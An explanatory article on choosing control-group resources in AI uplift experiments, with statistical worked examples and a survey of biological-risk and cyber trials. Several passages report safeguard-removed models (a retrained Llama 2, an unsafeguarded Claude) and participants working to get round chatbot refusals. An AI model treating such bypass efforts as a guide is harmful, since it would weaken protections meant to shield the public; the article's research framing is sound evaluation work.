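# What the Control Group May Use in AI Uplift Experiments

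## What does the control group in an uplift experiment stand for?

An uplift experiment measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative. This change, called uplift, can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers give some participants the model and compare their results with those of a control group that works without it. The control group represents the alternative, so the result depends on what that group may use (a search engine, a textbook, an expert, an older chatbot) as well as on how good the model is.

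The model is typically a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about 16 studies. All of the specialists had run uplift experiments or were running one in the summer of 2025. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology and biological risk, and the others covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences, among other fields. Seven were designed at least partly to test whether a model could help an attacker do serious damage. The median study had 110 participants.

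### Why researchers test people and not only the model

Laboratories can also assess a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that the model answers alone, usually with automatic scoring. They can rerun a benchmark on every new model within hours, whereas an uplift experiment needs a new group of people each time and sometimes takes weeks. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink's *Long-Form Tasks* still calls uplift experiments the gold standard for measuring whether a model is useful to a scientist, because a model can know a great deal about a subject and be poor at guiding a person through a long piece of work.

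A medical study gives an unusually clear example of the two methods disagreeing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten short medical scenarios and asked 1,298 people in the UK what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who could consult the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people without an assigned model, who could use whatever they would normally use at home (mostly web search or their own knowledge). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged urgency.

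The transcripts partly show what went wrong. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out needed information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam-style questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. No benchmark score could have revealed this gap, because benchmarks test models without users. All three models date from 2024, and people may well get more out of current ones.

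Governments and AI developers care about the human result because the risks that worry them involve people using a model. Several developers' published safety policies tie precautions to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report on their safety tests. Governments also pay for uplift experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, commissioned one from the research organisation RAND because it was unclear how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and set everyone the same kinds of hacking exercise. On the easiest exercise,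 AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training, but the uplift estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises with or without AI.

### Two arms and a coin toss

AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study in which 500 people recruited online did ordinary workplace tasks, such as organising and prioritising work or explaining information to others. The researchers randomly gave some of them a language model. These people formed the treatment arm, the group that has the model under test, usually in addition to everything the other group has. The rest formed the control arm. On average, the treatment arm scored 25% more points, with no significant difference in the time taken. The effects varied by task. AI made no significant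 difference to anything the researchers measured on the planning task, but it cut the time taken to explain information by 42%, with quality about the same.

Experimenters have to assign people to groups at random because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more motivated. Comparing them with everyone else would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the model.

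Statisticians make this precise with the idea of potential outcomes. Each participant has two possible scores on a task: the score they would get with the model, written Y(1), and the score they would get without it, written Y(0). The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the uplift for that person. Nobody can observe it, since a person who has done a task with the model cannot go back and do it for the first time without. Here are four imaginary workers whose two scores, for once, are both visible:

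| Worker | Score with the model, Y(1) | Score without it, Y(0) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| D | 17 | 11 | +6 |
| Average | 13 | 11 | +2 |

The true average uplift is 2 points. A real experiment would show only one score per worker. If the workers could choose, A and D, who gain from the model, might well take it, and B and C might not. Those with the model would then average 15.5 and those without it 11.5, an apparent uplift of 4 points, twice the true average.

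If two of the four people are randomly assigned to the treatment arm, there are six possible pairs, and the six resulting experiments would show differences of 2, 0, 4, 0, 4 and 2 points. A single draw can give the wrong answer, which is why small experiments produce uncertain results, but the average over all six draws is exactly 2. In general, under random assignment, the average score in the treatment arm is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(1) for everybody in the experiment, the average score in the control arm is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(0), and the difference between them estimates the average uplift. This is the uplift from having access to the model, because someone who gets the model and ignores it still counts in the treatment arm.

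### What "without the model" leaves open

The third column of that table doesn't show what resources the workers had. Worker A scores 10 without the model, but would probably get different scores with no other help, with a search engine, and with a helpful colleague. Each score would imply a different uplift from the same model, so Y(0) is always the score with a particular set of resources. The baseline toolset is everything the control arm may use, and whoever designs the experiment chooses it.

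People who read an uplift result usually want to know about the counterfactual, meaning what the participants would have achieved if the model had not been available. An office worker who loses access to a chatbot still has web search, old documents to copy from and someone at the next desk, so a control arm can stand for the counterfactual only if it has those things too. If it lacks them, it represents a situation that hardly anyone is in, and part of the measured uplift comes from the missing resources rather than the model. Paskov and colleagues class this as a problem of construct validity, the question of whether a study measures what it claims to measure. Random assignment does not solve it, because it ensures only that the difference between the arms comes, apart from chance, from the difference in what the researchers gave them.

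In the medical experiment, Bean and colleagues let the control arm use any method its members would use at home, so their result is fairly direct evidence of whether a person with a worrying symptom is better off asking one of the tested models. In the office experiment, AISI defines its control arm as working without AI tools. This suits a question about what AI adds to work done without it, but is less informative about what a new model would add in an office whose staff already use an older one.

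### The trouble with the word "uplift"

The field has no agreed definition of "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, collects conflicting uses of the word. RAND has applied it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. AISI has framed uplift studies around bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic has used the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without defining it precisely enough for a researcher to measure. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and in one 2024 document used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not involve human performance.

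Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the word implies improvement and some studies find none. The preferred term in the guidelines is "treatment effect", which doesn't imply that the effect is good. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a laboratory pilot, describes uplift as "not well defined" and hard to measure. It recommends recording success at several points along a procedure rather than judging it once at the end.

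These disagreements would matter less if every result were reported with its comparison. The guidelines offer a template sentence for reporting a finding, with slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the comparison ("compared with [counterfactual]"), the outcome, and the study period. They use "counterfactual" for the comparison condition itself, whether or not it matches what people would really have had. In the cyber experiment, "AI gave novices an uplift of 18 percentage points" could be misread as describing AI in general. The full statement would say that the result is for novices on one exercise, compared with similar novices who had no AI access. If the comparison group had used an earlier model, the uplift might have been close to zero, even with the same models under test.

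One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed used programming assistants to explain that a measured benefit is "always relative to something". Programmers already had editors that completed words and lines before GitHub's Copilot, so any measured benefit of Copilot is a benefit over whichever of those tools the control group had.

### Control conditions and baselines

The term "baseline" is almost as ambiguous. Some researchers use it for a measurement of the participants before the experiment starts, and others use it for the control arm. Paskov and colleagues propose using "control condition" for the comparison group that a single study uses to work out what the AI caused, and "baseline" for a reference point for comparing the size of uplift across studies or over time. They call a fixed baseline, such as the tools that people had in a given year, a "reference baseline".

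The two can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer tests one new model a year. The first control arm has no AI, and each later control arm has the previous year's model. Each of the first three trials finds an uplift of 5 points. Each trial is sound, and the developer can truthfully report a small gain each time. If the participants and tasks are comparable and the gains add up, people with the third model now score 15 points above people with no AI, but none of the reports includes that number. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Measuring all three models against one reference baseline would show the total. But as the years pass, fewer people are in the situation that an old reference baseline describes, and a large uplift over it reveals little about what the newest model adds.

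### What the designer has to decide

The first decision is which resources the control group may use. According to Paskov and colleagues, some studies restrict the group to basic web search or other tools without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models, warns that a control group with ordinary web access still leaves the designer many choices, and that matching it to a realistic level of risk is not straightforward.

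Anthropic has described a control condition as "2023 level online resources", in an attempt to keep the influence of AI out of the comparison. But people no longer use the web of 2023, and search engines increasingly have AI built in.

The date leads to the most contested choice, which is whether the control arm should have the AI models that the public already has. An internet-only control, with web access but no AI chat models, can show what AI adds to a world of search engines. To show what one more release would add, the control arm needs an existing-AI baseline, a toolset that includes public models. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need both answers, and they can differ a great deal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of the capability thresholds now in use refer to increases in human ability without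 specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI, so the developer's own safety policy may not settle which answer counts.

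## How does the control group's toolset change the measured uplift?

Giving the control group fewer resources than people have in practice usually overstates a model's usefulness, but it can also understate it. For a task that people either complete or fail, the size and direction of the error depend on four success rates. Y(w) and Y(r) are the shares of people who succeed without the model, using either a weak toolset, w, or a realistic one, r, which contains everything in w plus the other things people would use in practice. Y(M+w) and Y(M+r) are the shares who succeed with each toolset when they also have the model, M.

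If both arms have the weak toolset, the experiment measures an uplift of Y(M+w) − Y(w). If both have the realistic one, it measures Y(M+r) − Y(r). Subtract the realistic uplift from the weak one, regroup the terms, and the excess is:

**[Y(r) − Y(w)] − [Y(M+r) − Y(M+w)]**

The missing resources would have improved the results of people without the model by Y(r) − Y(w), and the results of people with it by Y(M+r) − Y(M+w). So the weak toolset exaggerates uplift whenever the first difference is larger than the second.

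### When the model replaces what is missing

Suppose the weak toolset is a single textbook and the realistic one is the textbook plus web search. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook only (weak) | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Textbook and web search (realistic) | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |
| Gain from web search | 20 points | 5 points | | |

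Web search adds 20 points to the scores of people without the model but only 5 to the scores of people with it, because the model has already given them most of what they would have found. The textbook-only experiment therefore measures an uplift 20 − 5 = 15 points higher than it would if both groups could search the web, and this excess is half of the uplift it measured. In economics terms, the model and the search engine are substitutes, because having one reduces the value of the other.

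In the extreme case, a model only repeats what a competent person could find online. It would take textbook readers from 10% to 30% but wouldn't help people who have the web. The measured uplift would therefore be 20 points with the weak toolset and zero with the realistic one.

Those 20 points are still a real effect of the model on people who have only a textbook. They become spurious uplift when readers take them as an estimate for people who have the web, as they nearly always will.

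Some substitution between the model and the control group's tools is hard to avoid, because the model cannot add a success where a person would have succeeded anyway. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) works this out for drugs that cause an allergic reaction in some patients, and the same reasoning fits uplift. If the model is enough to make a fixed share of people succeed, never makes anyone fail, and the people in that share are equally common among those who would have succeeded without it and those who would have failed, then the uplift is that share multiplied by the control group's failure rate. The uplift therefore shrinks as better tools lower that failure rate.

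In the example, the model rescues one third of the textbook readers who would have failed (30 of every 90). With web search but no model, 70 of every 100 people fail, and one third of 70 is about 23. The uplift would fall from 30 points to 23 even if the model and the search engine helped people independently of each other. The further fall to 15 happens because the two tend to help the same people. Huitfeldt and colleagues call their assumptions strong, and a researcher would need evidence before relying on them for a particular task.

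A researcher can measure all four rates in one experiment with four groups, called a factorial trial. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) define the interaction between two treatments as the success rate with both, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. If the treatments are the model and web search, the interaction is 45 − 40 − 30 + 10 = −15 points, which is the excess from the formula above with its sign reversed. Walter and Belo warn that factorial trials often have too few participants to detect interactions.

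### When the model makes other resources more useful

Now suppose the weak toolset is a search engine, and the realistic one adds specialist software that few beginners can use without help. Without the model, 10% of people succeed with the search engine alone and 15% succeed with both tools. With the model, those rates rise to 20% and 40%. The second rises more because the model can explain what the software does and what to type.

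The uplift is 10 points with the weak toolset and 25 with the realistic one. The software adds 5 points for people without the model and 20 for people with it, so the formula gives an excess of 5 − 20 = −15 points. A safety team that left the software out to keep the experiment simple would report less than half of the uplift that people could get. Economists call resources that increase each other's value complements. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in pairs of risk factors. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* explains that they call it synergism when two causes strengthen each other's effect and antagonism when they weaken it.

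Even a simple resource can make an AI model more useful. In the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which substantially confused them. A reliable equipment manual might have helped these volunteers more than it helped the control arm, which had no such errors to correct. This is a guess about one resource, but it shows why a sparse toolset is not automatically the cautious choice. Such a toolset can overstate or understate the danger, depending on how people would combine the model with the resources the researchers removed.

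### When only the control arm lacks tools

In both examples so far, the two arms have the same toolset and differ only in the model. A worse error is to give the treatment arm the realistic toolset and the control arm the weak one. The experiment then measures Y(M+r) − Y(w), which splits into two parts:

**Y(M+r) − Y(w) = [Y(M+r) − Y(r)] + [Y(r) − Y(w)]**

The first bracket is the uplift over realistic tools. The second is the value of the missing resources to people without the model, which the experiment wrongly counts as uplift. With the textbook and the search engine, the measured uplift would be 45 − 10 = 35 points, of which the model caused 15 and web search 20. With the specialist software, it would be 40 − 10 = 30 points instead of 25. This error therefore inflates uplift for both substitutes and complements, as long as the missing resources help people without the model. In the textbook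 example, a model that did nothing would appear to add 20 points, because the treatment arm could search the web and the control arm could not. If both arms had only the textbook, that model would correctly show no uplift.

An AI product can introduce an unintended second difference between the treatment and control arms. If the treatment arm uses a chatbot that searches the web and the control arm has no search engine, the control arm lacks both AI and web search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a treatment arm that receives both AI and dedicated training, which makes it impossible to tell which produced the gain. It recommends giving the control arm an interface with the same layout and the same access to information, with only the AI features switched off.

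The opposite imbalance understates uplift. If the treatment arm had only the model and the textbook while the control arm could search the web, the measured uplift would be 40 − 30 = 10 points, even though the model adds 15 points for people who have the web.

### Points and multiples

Researchers can report the same result as a difference ("15 points more") or as a ratio ("1.5 times as many"), and the toolset affects the two differently. A model that adds exactly 15 points with any toolset might raise the success rate from 10% to 25% for people with the weak toolset and from 30% to 45% for people with the realistic one. The toolset makes no difference to the uplift in points, but the ratio is 2.5 with the weak toolset and 1.5 with the realistic one. A model that instead multiplied every success rate by 1.5 would have the same ratio with both toolsets, but its uplift would be 5 points with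 the weak one and 15 with the realistic one. Walter and Belo state the general rule that if two treatments do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another, unless one of them has no effect. The claim that the toolset made no difference to uplift is therefore incomplete without the scale.

Medical researchers have argued about the two scales for decades. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use trial data on drugs that lower blood pressure. Treatment cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its untreated level in both moderate-risk and mild-risk patients. Without treatment, about 200 per 1,000 moderate-risk patients had a stroke, so treatment prevented 80 strokes per 1,000. Only 15 per 1,000 mild-risk patients had one, so it prevented 6. Doctors would have to treat about 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared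 with 167 mild-risk patients, a difference that the ratio alone doesn't show.

The control rate also limits the ratio. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the control rate, as Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains in its handbook. In the textbook example, a perfect model could reach a ratio of 10 against the weak toolset but only 3.3 against the realistic one. If a developer's policy set its danger threshold at a tripling of the success rate, no model could reach it on a task that more than a third of the control group completed. Weaker control tools would make the same threshold easier to reach.

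When the control arm's success rate is near zero, the ratio becomes unstable as well as large. Suppose an experiment has 50 people in each arm, and 10 people with the model succeed. If two people in the control arm succeed, the ratio is 5. If only one does, the ratio is 10. One participant's luck can therefore double or halve the ratio, while the difference only moves between 16 and 18 points. If no one in the control arm succeeds, the difference is 20 points, but the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Cochrane describes a common fix, which is to add 0.5 to each count of successes and failures. Here that gives a ratio of 21, which depends heavily on the 0.5 added.

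Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, shows that when the data cannot rule out a denominator of zero, a valid confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded, and the experimenter has learned little or nothing about the ratio's size. Statistical methods that always return a finite interval can fall far short of their stated confidence level, so a different calculation does not solve the problem. Taking tools away from the control group pushes its success rate, the denominator of the uplift ratio, towards zero. A weak toolset therefore tends to inflate the ratio and make it less reliable.

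Uplift expressed as a ratio also depends on whether we count successes or failures. If 90% of the control arm and 98% of the treatment arm succeed, the model has raised success by a factor of 1.09 and cut failure by a factor of 5. The difference in percentage points is the same size either way, in this case 8 points. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar case in Brazil, where rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have skilled help when giving birth, and poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to go without it.

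### Why two models can swap places

Two models compared with the same control arm always rank in the same order whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference, because the researcher divides by or subtracts the same number. The two measures can rank the models differently when the control rates differ, as they often do when teams choose different toolsets. Suppose one team gives its control arm very little and finds that model A raises the success rate from 4% to 20%. Another team gives its control arm a rich set of tools and finds that model B raises the success rate from 40% to 65%. Model A has the higher ratio (5 against about 1.6), but model B has the larger difference (25 points against 16). Neither comparison shows which model is more useful, because nobody knows how model A would have done alongside the richer tools.

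Ratios and differences can rank the same gaps differently, and how often they do depends on the data. Houweling and colleagues ranked 43 low- and middle-income countries by the gap between rich and poor, using both measures. The two rankings agreed only weakly for skilled help at birth (a correlation of 0.32) but were almost identical for care during pregnancy (0.97).

The absolute and relative gaps between two groups can also move in opposite directions over time when the rates in both groups rise or fall together (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015, *Measuring health disparities*). Suppose a control arm's success rate rose from 5% to 20% over two years as public tools improved, and the treatment arm's rose from 15% to 40%. Uplift would double from 10 to 20 percentage points, while the ratio of the two rates would fall from 3 to 2. Two developers with the same data could then truthfully report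 opposite trends in how much their models help attackers.

The remedy is to publish both measures along with the success rates behind them. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, recommends reporting both relative and absolute results, largely because ratios alone can lead readers to overestimate a treatment's effect.

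Even with these rates, a reader cannot reliably calculate what the uplift would have been against a control group with better tools. Suppose the model raised textbook users' success rate from 10% to 40%, and another source shows that 30% of people with web search succeed without the model. A reader could predict the success rate with both web search and the model in three ways. Adding the same 30 points gives 60%, multiplying by the same ratio of 4 gives an impossible 120%, and assuming that the model again helps a third of those who would otherwise fail gives 53%. The actual rate in the example was 45%. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe the same problem when doctors apply a published effect to a patient with a different level of risk. The prediction depends on the scale used, and is right only if the effect on that scale stays the same across risk levels. Colnet and colleagues prefer the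 difference for applying results to new populations, although for yes-or-no outcomes their argument holds only at some baseline rates. For uplift, the safe approach is to measure Y(M+r) directly.

### Control groups that almost always succeed or fail

If 95% of the control arm completes the task, no model can add more than 5 percentage points. This ceiling effect can make a powerful model look useless. It occurred in the laboratory pilot, where volunteers without AI completed most of the procedure. A floor effect occurs when almost nobody completes the task, as in the harder hacking exercises of Aguirre and colleagues. Such results cannot distinguish a model that gives no help from one that gets people most of the way and then leaves them stuck.

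Houweling and colleagues calculate these limits for two groups of equal size. If half of all participants succeed, the groups' success rates can differ by up to 100 percentage points. If 5% or 95% succeed overall, the rates can differ by at most 10 points. Readers can therefore quickly check any report of "no large uplift" from an experiment with equal arms by calculating the success rate across both arms and seeing whether a large uplift was possible.

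The control group's tools can push its scores towards the task's ceiling or its floor. Giving every participant an expert to help them could bring nearly all of them to the ceiling, and giving them no resources could leave them on the floor. If scores are too close to the ceiling, making the task harder is better than taking resources away from everyone, because the study still tests people who have realistic tools. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends choosing a task that fits the threat being studied, and then adding obstacles such as a shorter time limit. The obstacles have to be ones that people would plausibly meet, or they will handicap participants unrealistically, as removing their tools would.

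Partial credit can reveal progress when everyone fails a task, and completion time can reveal a benefit when everyone succeeds. In AISI's office experiment, the benefit for explanations showed up only in the time they took. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for these floors and ceilings in a pilot, while the researchers can still change the task.

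### When the success rate matters more than the uplift

Uplift measures how much a model adds to the success rate, but some decisions depend on the total rate. Among people with realistic tools, one model might raise the success rate for an attack from 1% to 5%, while another, tested on an easier form of the attack, might raise it from 60% to 64%. Each model adds 4 percentage points, or 40 successes for every 1,000 people who try, but the total is 50 successes with the first model and 640 with the second.

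For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the 40 extra successes are the better guide, since the release would cause them. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* makes a similar case for the additive scale in public health, where the load on hospitals depends on the number of extra patients rather than on a ratio. For a government deciding how much to spend on defence, the total success rate matters more. An attack that 64% of people can carry out is a serious problem whether they learned it from a chatbot or from the web, and an uplift of 4 points could make it look minor. The ratio would mislead in the other direction, because the first model multiplies success by 5 but 95% of people still fail.

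The treatment arm's success rate also has the advantage of not depending on the control arm. In the textbook example, when only the control arm lacked tools, the reported uplift of 35 points was wrong, but the 45% success rate with the model was right. If both arms had only the textbook, though, the treatment arm's 40% would be too low for people who also have the web. A success rate also does not show what caused it, since easy tasks and able participants raise it too. Only a control arm with realistic tools can show how many participants would have succeeded without the model.

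## What were control groups given in studies of planning and knowledge?

In most studies of AI and biological risk, participants do tasks on paper or at a computer, such as answering questions or drafting a plan. Nearly all the control groups in these studies could use the web but not AI. They differed in how long they could use the web, which sources they could consult and how much their members already knew. Two of the earliest studies had no control group.

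### Demonstrations without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students with no scientific training worked alongside instructors in three groups of three or four people. Every group had GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), several other chatbots and search engines. Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The paper concludes that language models will make such pathogens widely accessible once scientists credibly identify them, but it describes the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records.

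A few months later, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants spent one to three hours posing as bioterrorists who wanted a historical pandemic virus. Each questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one retrained to drop them. Meta had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Participants could also search the web. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the key information. Nobody obtained all of it, although one person came very close.

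The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to one without. The first usually refused openly malicious requests and the second nearly always tried to answer them, which bears directly on whether developers should publish weights. The comparison does not measure uplift, because every participant had a model. In the earlier notation, the researchers observed something like Y(M+r), the success rate with the model and the web, but had no estimate of Y(r), the rate with the web alone. We can't assume that Y(r) was close to zero, because according to the paper, online resources and scientific publications contain enough to map out several feasible routes, at least for someone with the right skills.

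*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticizes the hackathon paper for making no comparison with what is widely available on the internet. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that checks the citations in a policy paper arguing for a ban on powerful open-source models, objects that most of the evidence traces back to a single "experiment" without a control group.

In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of their paper, Gopal and colleagues answer this objection. They write that they are not claiming the information is unattainable elsewhere, but that language models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, by tutoring and advising them. That is reasonable, but "quickly" implies a comparison, which a second group with a search engine and the same three hours would have tested. The outcome was not obvious in 2023, because the models invented citations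 and facts, and participants lost considerable time to them. The objection is correct that the two demonstrations did not measure uplift, but that does not mean the uplift was zero.

### The first trials with an internet-only group

For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played attackers and wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, the control team had only the internet, and two other teams each had the internet plus one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The participants were not novices, and the suggested team had a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

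Eight specialists rated the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a viability score. Internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The report lists every team's score, and those scores give a 95% confidence interval for the uplift of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an improvement of nearly a quarter over the internet-only average. With only four control teams, one unusual team can change the result a great deal. One control team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario it had been given, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed.

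The scores of three extra teams, all with chatbots, depended heavily on who was in the team. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. A team skilled at bypassing chatbot safeguards produced the best, with a score of 5.24, mostly by reading the academic literature carefully. Its plan did not go through the judges' final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. None of the three teams had an internet-only counterpart, so their scores can't show whether a chatbot helps beginners more than it helps experienced people.

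Mouton and colleagues also barred the control teams from using print, the dark web and sources in languages other than English, limits that no attacker would accept. The same limits applied to all the teams, so they would have inflated the measured uplift only if the chatbots could replace the missing sources. The teams' comments suggest that the chatbots of 2023 mostly could not. One team said its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the literature, and others went back to Google after the model refused to answer.

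OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals for hours rather than teams for weeks. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course each completed five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Half of each group served as controls and could use their existing knowledge and the internet, including online databases and articles. The other half also had GPT-4. Control participants who used any generative AI, including AI built into search engines, were disqualified. Everyone, including the control participants, received training in how to use language models, which removed one possible difference between the arms.

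On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the study had tested nothing else. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. The difference between the two gains may therefore reflect the version of the model as well as expertise, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

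The time limit probably did little to hold back the control group in this study, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the typical participant needed about three hours. Its members worked alone, and the experts had to hand in their phones, whereas a scientist with a difficult question would normally ask a colleague. GPT-4 was also restricted, since it could not browse the web or run data analysis. OpenAI said dangerous information was easier to find online than expected, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on most of the tasks, so there was still room for a better model to help.

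The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summed up this period by saying that people with the internet alone obtained information related to bioweapons at similar rates to people with AI. That is a fair description of the averages, but it is weaker than it sounds as evidence that chatbots added nothing, because OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects, and RAND's main comparison had just 12 teams.

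### Anthropic's trials

In several trials described by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the treatment group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic justified its choice of control group by arguing that the usefulness of AI should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet.

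The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, adds details of the trial for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025. The groups had 8 to 10 members, recruited through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The comparison lists no human uplift trial for the other six developers. (OpenAI was one of the six, so its GPT-4 study from the year before evidently did not count.)

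According to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors in their plans. This result was one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

Groups of this size can reveal a large effect but can't measure it precisely. If two groups of nine people have equally spread-out scores, the 95% confidence interval around the difference between them extends about one standard deviation in each direction. A true effect of half a standard deviation could easily go unnoticed, and an observed effect of one and a half could reflect a true effect anywhere from half to two and a half. A developer can reasonably tighten its precautions on evidence like this, but it would have much less reason to declare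 a model safe because the estimate fell just short of an exact multiple.

Someone planning such a crime would have more than two days and could use books, courses, paid journals and acquaintances with relevant training. By 2025 they could also use publicly available chatbots. The treatment group, meanwhile, had a Claude model without safeguards, which the public does not have. If the other resources would partly have replaced Claude, the design of both arms raises the measured uplift above what releasing the model with safeguards would cause. Overestimating is defensible when a developer wants to know how dangerous a model could be if its safeguards failed, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of the product as sold.

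Later trials also compared people assisted by different models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of this 2026 model, covers one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 of the maximum in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic form of Mythos Preview (one that can carry out many steps of a task by itself). People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people assisted by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

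The gap between 0.27 and 0.68 is the gain over the control condition, which is 41 percentage points or a ratio of about 2.5. The drop from 6.6 errors to 4.3, about a third, is the newer model's benefit to people who would otherwise have had the older one. Of the results in this section, this drop comes closest to showing the effect of one more release when capable AI is already available. But without the uncertainty around each average, it's hard to say how firmly the trial established it.

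Anthropic has since changed what it is trying to rule out. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the company's thresholds now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but says they do not meet this threshold. Outperforming a control group that has a search engine is therefore no longer enough to meet it. A trial to test for the new threshold would need a comparison group with access to a human expert, or at least a record of how experts perform on the same task.

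### Novices with up to 13 hours per task

The company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran a study that includes an expert record of this kind. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of tasks, all done at a computer. Most questions had a limit of 90 minutes, the harder sets allowed four to six hours, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

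Control participants could use ordinary web search and other sources of information, but no language models. They had to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written summaries. The treatment group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. People in the treatment group could check one model's answer against another's, as they could outside a study.

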